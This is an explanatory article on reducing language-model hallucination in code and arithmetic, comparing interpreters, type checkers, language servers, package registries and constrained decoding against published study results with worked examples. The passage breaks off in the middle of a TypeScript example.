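# Using interpreters, language servers and other tools to reduce hallucination in language models

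## Fabricated names, wrong values and the tools that can check them

A large language model can write a working program, explain a software library or answer a sum, all by predicting which text should come next. Programmers have long had other software to check such things. Compilers reject faulty code, interpreters run code, and catalogues list which packages exist. Connecting a model to these tools is one way to reduce hallucination, the fluent statement of false information.

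Suppose a user asks for a line of Python that adds a price to a list, and the model writes `prices.push(4)`. Python lists have no `push` method (JavaScript arrays do, but the Python equivalent is `append`), so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. Here `push` is a fabricated identifier, which is a name of a function, method, parameter, module or package that does not exist in the code or library it refers to.

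Now suppose the user asks for 4,837 × 6,219 and the model replies 30,071,303, with no sign of doubt. The product is 30,081,303, so only one digit in the middle is wrong. This is a wrong value, a result that differs from what a correct computation or lookup gives. Both examples are deliberately easy. In practice, these errors occur mostly with less familiar libraries and longer calculations, where a reader is also less likely to notice them.

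### Why a plausible name can beat a real one

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and no step checks them against the library. After `prices.`, the probabilities of `append` and `push` depend only on how well each fits the preceding text. For a Python list, `append` should be much more probable because the training text contains so many examples of it. For a method that appears there only a handful of times, a made-up name that follows the habits of similar libraries can be more probable than the real one.

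Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave this argument a mathematical form. They set generation beside a yes-or-no task: given a string, decide whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. Any language model can double as a classifier for the task, if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then prove that

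error rate in generation ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the misclassification rate comes from a half-and-half mixture of valid strings and random errors. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. So a model whose probabilities cannot separate real names from invented ones will write invented ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

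The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Method names follow conventions, so a guess is often right, but the same conventions make a wrong guess look plausible. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in the training data. Later training does not reliably remove this tendency, because most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

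Models can also get an interface wrong because it changed recently. The training text may hold plenty of examples, but all of the old version. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries made after the tested models' training data was collected. When the prompt included only a description of the change, about a quarter of the answers still failed to use the new interface. The eleven models were old, GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama among them, so that rate is out of date, but newer models can still make this mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program using LangChain, a fast-changing framework for building applications on language models. Three of the import lines, which tell Python where to find each component, did not fit the current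 version. For instance, the component `PyPDFLoader` exists, but it had moved from `langchain.document_loaders` to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

Whether a name exists therefore depends on the installed version. The old path doesn't exist in the current LangChain, so there it is as much a fabricated identifier as `OpenAIGym`, an invented name that Majdoub and colleagues found in another program. The old path is far easier to repair, though.

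### What counts as a hallucination in code

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) start from a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For a program, they take those facts to be the existing libraries and their interfaces, together with any context the user supplied. A missing module, an invented function, an invented parameter and a data type that the library does not accept all conflict with those facts. A missing bracket does not, and they compare it to a grammatical mistake.

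Much of the literature defines hallucination more broadly. Miranda-Pena and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one by Tian and colleagues, which includes plausible code that cannot execute or does not meet the requirements. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, also include code that is semantically wrong or does not match the user's intent. They list the difference between a hallucination and an ordinary mistake as one of the field's open problems, and it is hard to see what difference remains under a definition that broad.

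The choice changes the numbers. Majdoub and colleagues went by hand through 100 programs that Mistral and DeepSeek models had written with frameworks like LangChain, and recorded 228 import errors. Of these, 93 gave a wrong path to something real, 28 named something that did not exist and 17 relied on outdated interfaces. That makes 138 conflicts with the facts about a library. Another 79 were imports that the model simply forgot. A program without them cannot run, so the wide definition admits them and the total rises to 217, with not one more invented name. (The remaining 11 were imports the program never used.)

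The narrow definition suits the study of tools better, because software can look up whether code conflicts with a library, but not what was intended. From here on, hallucination in code has the narrow meaning.

### What each tool can answer

Tools help by making the output depend on an answer from outside the model, which is called grounding. Each kind of tool answers a narrow type of question.

| Tool | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer |
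|---|---|---|
| Interpreter: runs code and returns its output or an error | What does this code produce on this input? | Is that what the user wanted? What would the lines that did not run have done? |
| Static checker: a compiler, type checker or similar program that finds errors without running the code | Do the names, arguments and types fit the available definitions? | What value will come out? Is a valid name the right one? |
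| Language server: a background program that answers an editor's questions about a code base | Where is this name defined, what is its type, what can follow this dot? | Which of the available names does the task need? |
| Package registry: a public catalogue such as PyPI (Python) or npm (JavaScript) | Does a package with this name exist? | Is it the intended package, and is it safe? |

The tools in the table handle `prices.push(4)` differently. The interpreter raises an error only if execution reaches the line, so a call inside a branch for unusual inputs can go undetected through many test runs. A static checker such as Pyright or mypy reads the whole file and issues a diagnostic, an error message tied to a place in the code, if it can infer that `prices` is a list. A language server can help sooner because it supplies the menu that an editor shows after a dot. For `prices.`, that menu includes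 `append`, `extend` and `insert` but not `push`. The registry can't help here because lists are part of Python itself.

Only the interpreter can catch a wrong product. A static checker accepts `total = 30071303` because 30071303 is a valid integer. Running `4837 * 6219` exposes the error, but a person or the model must first write the right expression.

A model can also use an identifier that exists but is wrong for the task. `prices.remove(2)` deletes the first item equal to 2, while `prices.pop(2)` deletes the item at position 2. On the list `[5, 2, 7]` both run, but `remove` leaves `[5, 7]` and `pop` leaves `[5, 2]`. If the task called for `pop` and the model wrote `remove`, every existence check passes, and on this list the mistake shows only when someone compares the result with the expected one. (On a list that contains no 2, `remove(2)` raises an error.) Existence checks can also miss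 malicious packages. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that an attacker who notices that models often invent a certain package name can publish a malicious package under it, after which the name passes an existence check.

### Where a tool can step in

A tool can fetch documentation before the model writes any code. The system that Majdoub and colleagues built lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official documentation, and filters the results to keep the import lines and short usage examples. The model then writes its program with these in the prompt. This doesn't always work, because Ashik and colleagues found that a model can still write the old interface when it has been given the new one.

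In constrained decoding, software removes every token that would break a rule before the model chooses the next one. If the rule allows only real list methods after `prices.`, the model cannot write `push` there. Miranda-Pena and colleagues derived such rules from docstrings, the descriptions that programmers embed in Python code. They could apply the method only to open models because it requires control over how the model picks its tokens.

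Software can check unfinished code as well as single tokens and whole programs. It can pause the model after a line, check the code so far, and discard the line if no continuation could make the code valid. An ordinary compiler is poorly suited to this check because it always rejects half a function, and a name that looks undefined may be defined ten lines later.

Checking the finished program is simpler. Majdoub and colleagues' system compiles the code without running it and compares each import with the installed packages. It looks up missing packages on PyPI and installs them, then returns any failure to the model for another attempt. This takes more time, because the model has already written everything that depended on the bad name.

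In all of these arrangements, a human decides in advance when the tool runs. The alternative is to let the model decide by writing a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format. The surrounding software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. This is the most flexible arrangement, but a model that assigns high probability to `push` may not look it up, even if `push` is wrong.

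### Measuring an improvement

The rate of invalid names is the share of generated programs that contain at least one fabricated identifier. Miranda-Pena and colleagues approximate it by counting programs that stop with one of four Python errors: attribute, import, type, or module not found. This is a rough approximation, because adding a number to a piece of text also raises a type error without any invented name. According to their paper's abstract, 8.1–40% of responses contain non-existent library features, but in the results 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's *errors* on one benchmark that involve such features. GPT-4 solved almost half of those tasks, so the share of its responses is about 4%.

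The compile error rate is the share of programs that a compiler rejects. It is much more informative for some languages than for others. Python, for example, compiles `prices.push(4)` and raises an error only when the line runs. Functional correctness is the share of programs that pass the task's tests, and papers often report it as pass@1, meaning one attempt per task. The labels can mislead, since Majdoub and colleagues use "code correctness rate" for the share of files that compiled, which is a much weaker standard than passing tests.

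A checker's precision is the share of flagged programs that contain a fabricated name, and its recall is the share of programs with a fabricated name that it flags. If 20 of 100 programs contain a fabricated name and a checker flags 16 programs, 12 of them correctly, its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%.

A tool can lower the rate of invalid names and still make the programs worse. For example, a model working unaided on 100 tasks might pass the tests on 50, write a fabricated name in 10, and fail the other 40 for unrelated reasons. A constraint then restricts the model to a list of approved names, but the list omits a few real functions.

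- Six of the ten bad programs now contain only real names. One passes its tests; the other five use a wrong but existing identifier and fail.
- Five programs that used to pass needed a function missing from the list. The model substitutes something else, and they fail.

The rate of invalid names fell from 10% to 4%, but functional correctness also fell, from 50% to 46% (50 + 1 − 5).

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Granite 3B, a small IBM model, on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, with and without constraints. The constraints cut the rate of invalid features from 10.4% to 6.7% and raised the share of programs that ran from 33.6% to 36.3%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 8.9% to 6.5%. They attribute some such drops in their results to incomplete docstrings, and others to the model lacking a good alternative when the constraints rule out its first choice.

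### How often unaided models guess

Recent models still invent package names, which *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies, and still write code that does not compile when they are not shown the errors. They also hallucinate about facts in general. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates on its AA-Omniscience test of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

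This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

so correct answers drop out altogether. If a model got 60 questions out of 100 right, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, with the remaining 16 partly right or declined. Astra in fact ranks second on the same test for the share of questions it answers correctly. It knows a lot, and when it does not know, it guesses more often than not.

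The questions are also hard by design. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including software engineering, after a revision removed those that most models could already answer. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often models make errors in everyday use. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but those figures came from the older questions, so the 59% is not evidence that the rate has risen again.

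Models take the test without tools, but the result is relevant to how well they would use them. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that is poor at recognizing what it doesn't know will call tools it does not need and skip the ones it does. Among the 2025 models, they singled out Claude 4.5 Haiku as a type that may suit work with tools. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of just 26%, and when a model declines to guess, a tool can still be used to find the answer.

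## What a static checker can and cannot detect

A static checker finds more fabricated identifiers when it can infer more about each object in the program, and in Python it can sometimes infer very little.

### How a checker looks up a name

In these two lines a model tries to split a piece of text at its commas:

```python
line = "5,2,7"
parts = line.split(delimiter=",")
```

Python strings have a `split` method, but it has no `delimiter` parameter. The real parameter is `sep`. Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright detect calls that use the made-up name.

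1. The checker infers the type of `line`. The first line assigns text to it, so the type is `str`, Python's name for text.
2. It looks up `split` in its definition of `str`. The method exists, so the check continues. An invented method, such as `line.explode(",")`, would fail here.
3. It compares the arguments with the recorded signature, which lists the parameters `sep` and `maxsplit`. Neither matches `delimiter`, so the checker issues a diagnostic. It would also reject `sep=3`, because the signature asks for text and 3 is a number.

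The signature also gives the type of the result, a list of strings. The checker assigns that type to `parts`, so `parts.push("4")` on the next line would fail at step 2. If the checker loses track of a type, it can check little in later lines that depend on that type.

A type here is a set of possible values. Python's *Type system concepts*, part of the language's typing specification, makes `a.foo` an error unless every object in the type of `a` has a member called `foo`. For example, if a function returns either text or `None`, Python's value for "nothing", calling `split` directly on its result is an error because `None` has no such method.

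The checker needs definitions to do all of this. For a library, it takes them from the library's own code or from stub files, which list functions and their types but omit the code inside the functions.

### Where the lookup fails in Python

Python doesn't require programmers to declare types. When a checker cannot determine one, it falls back on a special type called `Any`, meaning unknown, and the specification tells it not to report an error that some possible type would avoid. Moving the `push` mistake into a function is enough to hide it:

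```python
def add_price(prices):
    prices.push(4)
```

Here `prices` could be any object, including one that has a `push` method, so the checker accepts the line even if the rest of the program only passes in lists. Writing `prices: list[int]` in the first line would restore the error. Mypy doesn't check the body of this function at all. According to Pyright's *mypy comparison*, Mypy by default skips every function without type annotations, while Pyright checks all functions.

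A library without type information causes the same problem on a larger scale. The PyPI page for *pandas-stubs*, a package that adds type information for the Python table library pandas, gives an example. The program rounds the numbers in one table but passes a second table as an argument that should be a whole number, a dictionary or a single column. Mypy reports no error until the user installs the stubs, after which both Mypy and Pyright flag the argument.

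Writing such stubs is slow because the parts of a library refer to one another. In pandas, one untyped attribute on an index makes the index's type partly unknown, which makes every table's type partly unknown too, because tables have indexes. *pandas type completeness*, from the makers of Pyrefly, a newer type checker, describes how the share of the stubs with full type information stayed at around 60–70% before jumping to 100%. A full score means that everything public has a type, though that type may be loose.

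Some function signatures accept any named argument. A model might write `pd.date_range("2026-01-01", periods=3, format="%Y")`, by analogy with other date functions that take a `format`. The pandas documentation lists no such parameter for `date_range`, but the signature ends in `**kwargs`, which in Python collects any further named arguments, so a checker that relies on this signature has to accept `format`. According to the documentation, these extra arguments have no effect. But in an older copy of the code, Xorbits' *Source code for pandas.core.indexes.datetimes*, `date_range` passes them to an inner function, so an argument that the inner function does not accept causes an error only when the program runs. A stub that left out `**kwargs` would let a checker catch the mistake earlier.

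Better stubs do not help when the type depends on the data. In pandas, `table["price"]` normally returns a single column, called a Series, but it returns a smaller table if two columns are both named `price`. For this reason, a contributor to pandas-dev's *Challenges in creating public pandas typing stubs* called the operation impossible to type statically. Calling `table["price"].to_frame()` works if the result is a Series but fails if it is a table, which has no `to_frame` method. A checker cannot determine which it will be without the column names.

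Pyrefly can track column names in some programs. It reports an unknown column only when it can prove from the source code that its list of columns is complete, for example when the table is written out in the code.

Lambdas, the short unnamed functions that data-science code uses heavily, cannot carry type annotations. This is often harmless, because the checker can infer the types from context. *Python type hints*, a 2022 post, shows that in `map(lambda x: x * 2, numbers)`, Mypy infers from the list that `x` is an integer. It can do this because it has types for both `map` and `numbers`. If the types for the surrounding call don't specify what it passes to the lambda, `x` becomes `Any` and the checker does not flag a fabricated method on it.

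### Sound and complete checkers

A sound checker never accepts an invalid program, and a complete checker never rejects a valid one. Here, an invalid program is one that uses a member or parameter that does not exist. (For unfinished code, the question is whether some continuation would make it valid.) One small function can illustrate both properties:

```python
def shout(x: object):
    return x.upper()
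```

The function `shout` calls `upper` on its argument. If the parameter is annotated `object`, which covers every value in Python, the specification requires an error because most values have no `upper` method. This holds even if the program only ever passes strings to `shout` and would run without error. A checker that treated every unknown value as `object` would be sound in this respect, but it would reject many working programs. If the annotation is `Any`, the checker must accept the function, even in a program that calls `shout(3)` and crashes. Treating everything as `Any` would make a checker complete, but it would not catch any errors.

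Mypy and Pyright are neither sound nor complete. They accept the hidden `push`, and they can reject working pandas code, because the pandas stubs deliberately allow less than pandas itself does. This is partly by design. The specification recommends that removing annotations should not produce new errors, so that programmers can add types to old code gradually. Checkers therefore report fewer errors when code has fewer annotations, and a clean report on unannotated code is weak evidence that the names it uses exist.

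By contrast, Java and C++ compilers need a type for every expression, and a program with a type error normally does not run. A Java programmer who declares `prices` as a `List<Integer>` and writes `prices.push(4)` gets a compile error, whether or not the call is inside a function, because Java's `List` has no `push`. The compiler also rejects some programs that would have worked, as with `shout`. This strictness is also why compiler errors are such useful feedback for a model writing in these languages.

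### What the checkers caught in practice

Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used programs written by six models for three sets of Python tasks that require libraries (DS-1000, ODEX and BigCodeBench). The models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. All are old, so the study is evidence about checkers, not about how often today's models invent names.

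They compared four ways of detecting what they call imaginary features, meaning programs that stop with one of the four Python errors described earlier. The first two were Mypy and Pyright. The third was a grammar, a set of rules built from docstrings that lists which names may follow a library's prefix, such as `np.` for the numerical library NumPy. The fourth was another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which judged whether the code would run. The table gives the share of imaginary features that each method flagged, as a range across the six models.

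| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |
| Docstring grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |

The 14–85% range that the paper reports for static analysis comes from Pyright alone. Mypy did much worse on BigCodeBench, perhaps because the benchmark's tasks involve writing a function, and Mypy skips unannotated functions by default. The o3-mini judge did better than Pyright on the DS-1000 programs from all three small models but far worse on those from the larger ones. It was also the slowest, at about four seconds per program, compared with two and a half for Pyright and one for Mypy. o3-mini is an old model, and a current one might judge better.

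These figures overstate how well the checkers detect the actual errors, because a program counted as caught if the checker flagged it for any reason. Miranda-Pena and colleagues therefore manually reviewed 200 of the imaginary-feature cases from each benchmark, recording whether the diagnostic concerned the actual error and whether a static method could plausibly have found it.

| Benchmark | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
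|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, roughly four out of five flagged programs were flagged for the wrong reason. One recurring cause was `datetime`, the name of both a Python module and a class inside it, where the form of the import led the checkers to report a false error. Such a flag is still a sign that something may be wrong, but a person or model that tries to fix the reported problem will be working on the wrong line.

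The last column is an estimate, based on human judgment, of what better tools might achieve. Two annotators labeled a third of the cases and agreed fairly well, then one person labeled the rest. The 70.5% estimate for ODEX looks generous, because in a separate count of causes, those that the paper considers feasible to detect (losing track of data or control flow, and breaking a library's definitions) made up 49% of the ODEX cases. The paper attributes the high figure to the many ODEX functions that return nothing, which is a real bug and easy for a checker to detect, but doesn't involve an invented name.

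Some of the cases that static methods supposedly can't catch contain no made-up names. In BigCodeBench, a prompt may mention a "dataset" without saying what kind. The model writes code for a pandas table, the hidden test supplies a NumPy array, and the program stops because arrays lack the methods of tables. Ambiguous prompts like this accounted for 34.1% of the BigCodeBench cases and 36.9% on ODEX, but only 1.1% on DS-1000, where the prompts are much longer. If only fabricated identifiers are counted, the share a checker could catch on BigCodeBench should therefore be higher than 48.5%, though the study does not give a figure.

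Two of the misses show different gaps in what the checkers can detect. In one, the program passed a list of pairs, `[(3,3),(3,4)]`, to NumPy's `random.choice`, which accepts only a one-dimensional array. Mypy and Pyright reported no error because the stubs do not record how many dimensions the argument should have. The parameter existed and the value was a list, so step 3 found no error.

The other is a plainer invention:

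```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')
```

`CountVectorizer` is a real class for counting words in texts, but it has no parameter called `punctuation_pattern`. The grammar missed this error because it applies its rules only after a library's name or usual abbreviation. The program had imported the class by name, with `from ... import CountVectorizer`, so the line had no such prefix. A type checker follows imports, so it could catch the invalid parameter at step 3 if it had a definition of the class.

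### Checking names without inferring types

*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a simpler method. The program imports the installed library, lists its functions, and compares each call in the generated code with that list. For `pd.read_exel`, it finds no such function in pandas and suggests the name with the most similar spelling. It needs neither stubs nor annotations. On 200 short Python programs, it flagged 141 of the 161 bad ones and none of the 39 good ones, for a recall of 87.6% and a precision of 100%.

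The test was much easier, however. Khati and colleagues selected bad programs that contained the kinds of error the method targets, and they covered only five libraries. Of these programs, 48 merely lacked an import. Recall was 84.5% for mistyped or invented calls alone. The perfect precision is based on only 39 good programs. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 7%, a sample that small would show no false alarms about 6% of the time.

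The method's weakness is automatic correction. It repaired 124 of the 161 bad programs, but choosing the most similar spelling can replace a fabricated identifier with one that exists but is wrong. In one case it changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task called for `np.mean`. The corrected line would pass any existence check, including the one that flagged the original.

### From detecting an error to repairing it

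A static checker's diagnostics do not always help a model find the right fix. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to repair about 5,500 programs that had failed to run, with help from Mypy, with help from Pyright, or with no checker. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that passed the tests rose from 47.7% to 49.1% with Mypy, 48.7% with Pyright and 49.3% with no checker. For programs by Gemma2 2B, the weakest model, repair worked considerably better without a checker. Their pass rate on BigCodeBench rose from 10.0% to 20.0% without one, but only to 10.9% with Mypy and 13.9% with Pyright.

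One likely reason is that a checker that finds nothing gives the repairing model nothing to work on. Mypy caught only 3% of Claude 3's imaginary features on BigCodeBench, and repair with Mypy did not change that model's pass rate. The test design also removed much of a checker's value. In ordinary use, especially before anyone has run the code, a checker is most useful for identifying bad programs. Every program in the test had already failed when run, so o3-mini did not need a checker for that.

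The paper's conclusion that repair left the hallucination rate unchanged is too pessimistic for DS-1000, where imaginary features fell from 8.1% of GPT-4's errors to between 1.7% and 2.4%, with or without a checker. On ODEX, their share of the remaining errors mostly rose, partly because fixing other errors leaves imaginary features as a larger fraction of the total. But that can't explain the result for Granite 3B, where the share roughly doubled, from 24.0% to between 46.6% and 48.9%, while the number of programs that failed to run hardly fell. Repair must have added imaginary features there, perhaps by replacing one error with another.

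### Using the grammar to prevent errors

The grammar was the weakest detector, but it can also prevent errors through constrained decoding. The Granite 3B result on DS-1000 described earlier, with fewer imaginary features and fewer passing programs, came from one of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Imaginary features became rarer in six of the nine and more common in three. The pass rate also fell in six of the nine. The worst result was for Qwen3 8B on DS-1000, where the rate of imaginary features barely changed, from 6.7% to 6.6%, while the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 29.9%.

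False alarms do more damage when a grammar restricts what the model can write than when a checker reviews finished code. The docstrings do not record every valid name, so the grammar rejects `tf.int32`, a real value in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A person could ignore a checker's mistaken warning about that value, but the grammar prevents the model from writing the correct line at all.

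Even a correct rule cannot ensure that the model gives the right answer. In one task, the model had to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart of points on stalks. Without the grammar, it used the parameter `use_line_collection`, which the installed library did not have. With the grammar, it used `linefmt`, `markerfmt` and `basefmt`. All three exist, but they control how the lines and markers look and do not make the plot horizontal.

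## Blocking invalid names while the model writes

A grammar built from docstrings blocks real names that the docstrings omit. A language server has a better list of names because it reads the code itself. Monitor-guided decoding uses a language server to restrict what a model can write after a dot (Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues, 2023, *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*).

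### From a dot to a list of allowed tokens

The paper's main example is a Java method that builds a record of a server's address. The model has to continue code that ends in `ServerNode.Builder.newServerNode().`. SantaCoder, a small code model, and OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 both used `host` and `port`. Neither name exists in the class, which is defined in another file of the project.

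1. The monitor, a small program that watches the model's output, waits until the text ends in a dot after an object.
2. It asks the language server what can follow. The server infers from the whole project that the object has the type `ServerNode.Builder`, and returns a list that includes `withIp`, `withPort` and `newServerNode`.
3. A name can take several tokens, so the monitor keeps every token that could begin a listed name. It sets the probability of all other tokens, `host` among them, to zero.
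4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 and picks a token. Here it picks `with`.
5. The monitor drops `newServerNode`, which does not start with `with`, and shortens the other two names to `Ip` and `Port`. The model writes `Ip`.
6. The name is now complete, so only a symbol that ends a name can follow, such as an opening bracket. After that the monitor waits for the next dot.

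If the server returns an empty list, the software abandons the attempt.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects, all published after the models' training data ended. The models had six attempts to complete each method from a dot onward. Blocking invalid names raised the share of cases in which at least one attempt compiled from 60.0% to 73.0% for SantaCoder and from 62.7% to 74.3% for text-davinci-003. For SantaCoder, the first name after the dot matched the original programmer's choice in 88.4% of cases, up from 82.4%. They did not run any tests on the code, so the study doesn't measure how often it worked.

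The same monitor can watch for other triggers. After `new` in Java, it can allow only classes that a program can create objects from. But each trigger covers only one kind of mistake. In one small test, the dot monitor led SantaCoder to the real method `withIpPort`, but the model then passed it one argument instead of two. Adding a monitor that counted arguments fixed this.

### Blocking names or showing them to the model

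A simpler option is to put the relevant definitions in the prompt and let the model write freely. When Agrawal and colleagues did this with SantaCoder, 64.6% of cases compiled, compared with 73.0% for the monitor alone and 75.0% for both together. In one case, SantaCoder on its own wrote the error code `ACCOUNT_NOT_FOUND`, which did not exist. With the definitions in the prompt, it wrote `ACCOUNT_NUMBER_EMPTY`, which existed but was wrong. With the monitor, it wrote `ACCOUNT_NUMBER_NOT_EXIST`, which was correct.

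*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes MARIN, a system that analyzes which files and functions the unfinished code depends on and adds a summary of them to the prompt. MARIN also arranges the valid method names in a tree of tokens, and when the model writes a method name, it can choose only tokens that continue a branch of the tree. MARIN requires arguments for methods that take them and blocks arguments for methods that don't.

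On calls near the start of a Java function, MARIN cut the average hallucination rate of six models from about 70% to 17%. Most of the reduction came from the prompt. When the prompt already included the full project summary, blocking lowered the rate by only 11.5 percentage points. The two studies' results probably differ on whether the prompt or blocking matters more because their prompts were such different sizes. Agrawal and colleagues set aside about 300 tokens for definitions, while Chen and colleagues allowed 7,000 for information about the project.

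MARIN's "hallucination rate" seems to include real methods that differ from the original programmer's choice, as well as fabricated identifiers. Throughout the results, the rate and the share of calls with the correct name add up to between 100% and 104%. Counting these real methods would also explain why the rate stays well above zero even when the model can only write names from the list.

### What rescaling does to the choice between real names

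Suppose a model is writing code to delete the item at position 2 of the Python list `prices`, and has written `prices.` so far. It gives a high probability to `delete`, but Python lists have no method with that name. For simplicity, this example treats each name as a single token.

| Name | Exists? | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` | No | 0.85 | 0 |
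| `remove` | Yes | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| `pop` | Yes | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The software divides both remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.15. The task needs `pop`, as in the earlier example, but the model now writes `remove` two times out of three, or every time if the software always takes the most probable token.

Blocking leaves `remove` twice as probable as `pop`, as it was before, because rescaling multiplies every surviving probability by the same factor. The mask contains no information about which method the task needs. A programmer who learned that `delete` does not exist would look for the real method closest to what they had meant, but rescaling ignores meaning. The outcome depends on a gap of five percentage points between two names that both had low probabilities. If the real names had shared a probability of 0.0015 instead of 0.15, the same two-to-one ratio would have produced 0.67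 and 0.33 from even weaker evidence.

The mistake is also harder to notice now. `prices.delete(2)` would have stopped the program with an error message, but `prices.remove(2)` may run without one.

### Why a valid next token is not enough

Blocking can also go wrong before the model reaches the invalid name. Suppose the next line can begin in two ways. The model gives branch A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of A's continuations are valid, perhaps because most of the methods the model would write there are missing from the installed version. Branch B has a probability of 0.1, and all of its continuations are valid.

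The first token of A breaks no rule, so token-by-token blocking still picks A 90% of the time. It then forces the model into the 1% of continuations that remain. The alternative is to condition on the whole line being valid. One could do this by letting the model write many complete lines and throwing away the invalid ones. The share of A among the lines that survive would be

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 8%

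So blocking makes A about eleven times as common as it should be, and the model gave A's few valid continuations very low probabilities.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) show the effect in ordinary prose in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, and blocked every token that contained it. The model kept starting words it could not finish properly, and wrote that scientists had "delved deep into investiging computionl modeles for intelligencen".

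Throwing away invalid outputs and trying again avoids this distortion but can take many attempts. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error, only about one in 20 attempts at a 300-token program will be free of errors. An earlier method called ASAp saves some of this work by recording each failed output and removing exactly that output's probability before the next attempt, but it still starts each attempt from the beginning.

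Approximately Aligned Decoding also removes the failed output's probability, but it keeps part of the text. Starting from the first token, it compares each token's new probability with its old one. It keeps the token if the probability has not fallen. Otherwise, the chance of keeping it is the new probability divided by the old. At the first token it rejects, the software picks a replacement, and the model continues from there.

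In the example, suppose A's only invalid continuations are two invented names, with probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.39, and the model writes the more probable one first. Removing it leaves A with 0.40 against B's 0.10, so A's share falls from 90% to 80%. The software then keeps A with a probability of 80/90, or 89%. If the model next writes the other invented name, A's share falls to 8%, and the software keeps A about 10% of the time. Over many runs, the model would end up in A about 11% of the time, close to the exact 8%.

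To test this on code, Melcer and colleagues built a detector on Pyright's language server. It has to check unfinished programs, so they designed it to miss errors rather than raise false alarms. It accepts `example(foo.bar` even if nothing has defined `foo`, because the line could continue as `example(foo.bar for foo in items)`, which defines it. They then ran StarCoder2, an open code model, on BigCodeBench. The table covers the 233 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark, where the 15-billion-parameter version wrote different programs depending on the method.

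| Method | Programs without a name error | Programs that pass the tests | Tokens generated per token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 83.1% | 21.4% | 1.00 |
| Token-by-token blocking | 93.0% | 22.1% | 1.01 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 97.6% | 25.9% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 97.6% | 26.1% | 1.56 |

Blocking removed more than half of the name errors but hardly changed the pass rate. Going back further raised the pass rate by 4.5 points and required generating 8% more tokens. This fits the argument about branches, because the useful place to make a correction is often several tokens before the one the detector flags. Over the whole benchmark, the pass rate rose only from 30.6% to 31.6%, because most programs never triggered the detector.

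A name error here means that the code used a variable or function that had not been defined. The count leaves out invented methods, such as `prices.push`, because Python reports those as attribute errors, which also have other causes.

### Checking types as well as names

A program can use only real names and still not compile. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that violations of type rules caused 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript programs written by six open models. Only 6% were errors of syntax, such as a missing bracket. They therefore built a checker that applies TypeScript's type rules as the model writes. In one of their examples, the program so far ends like this:

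```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

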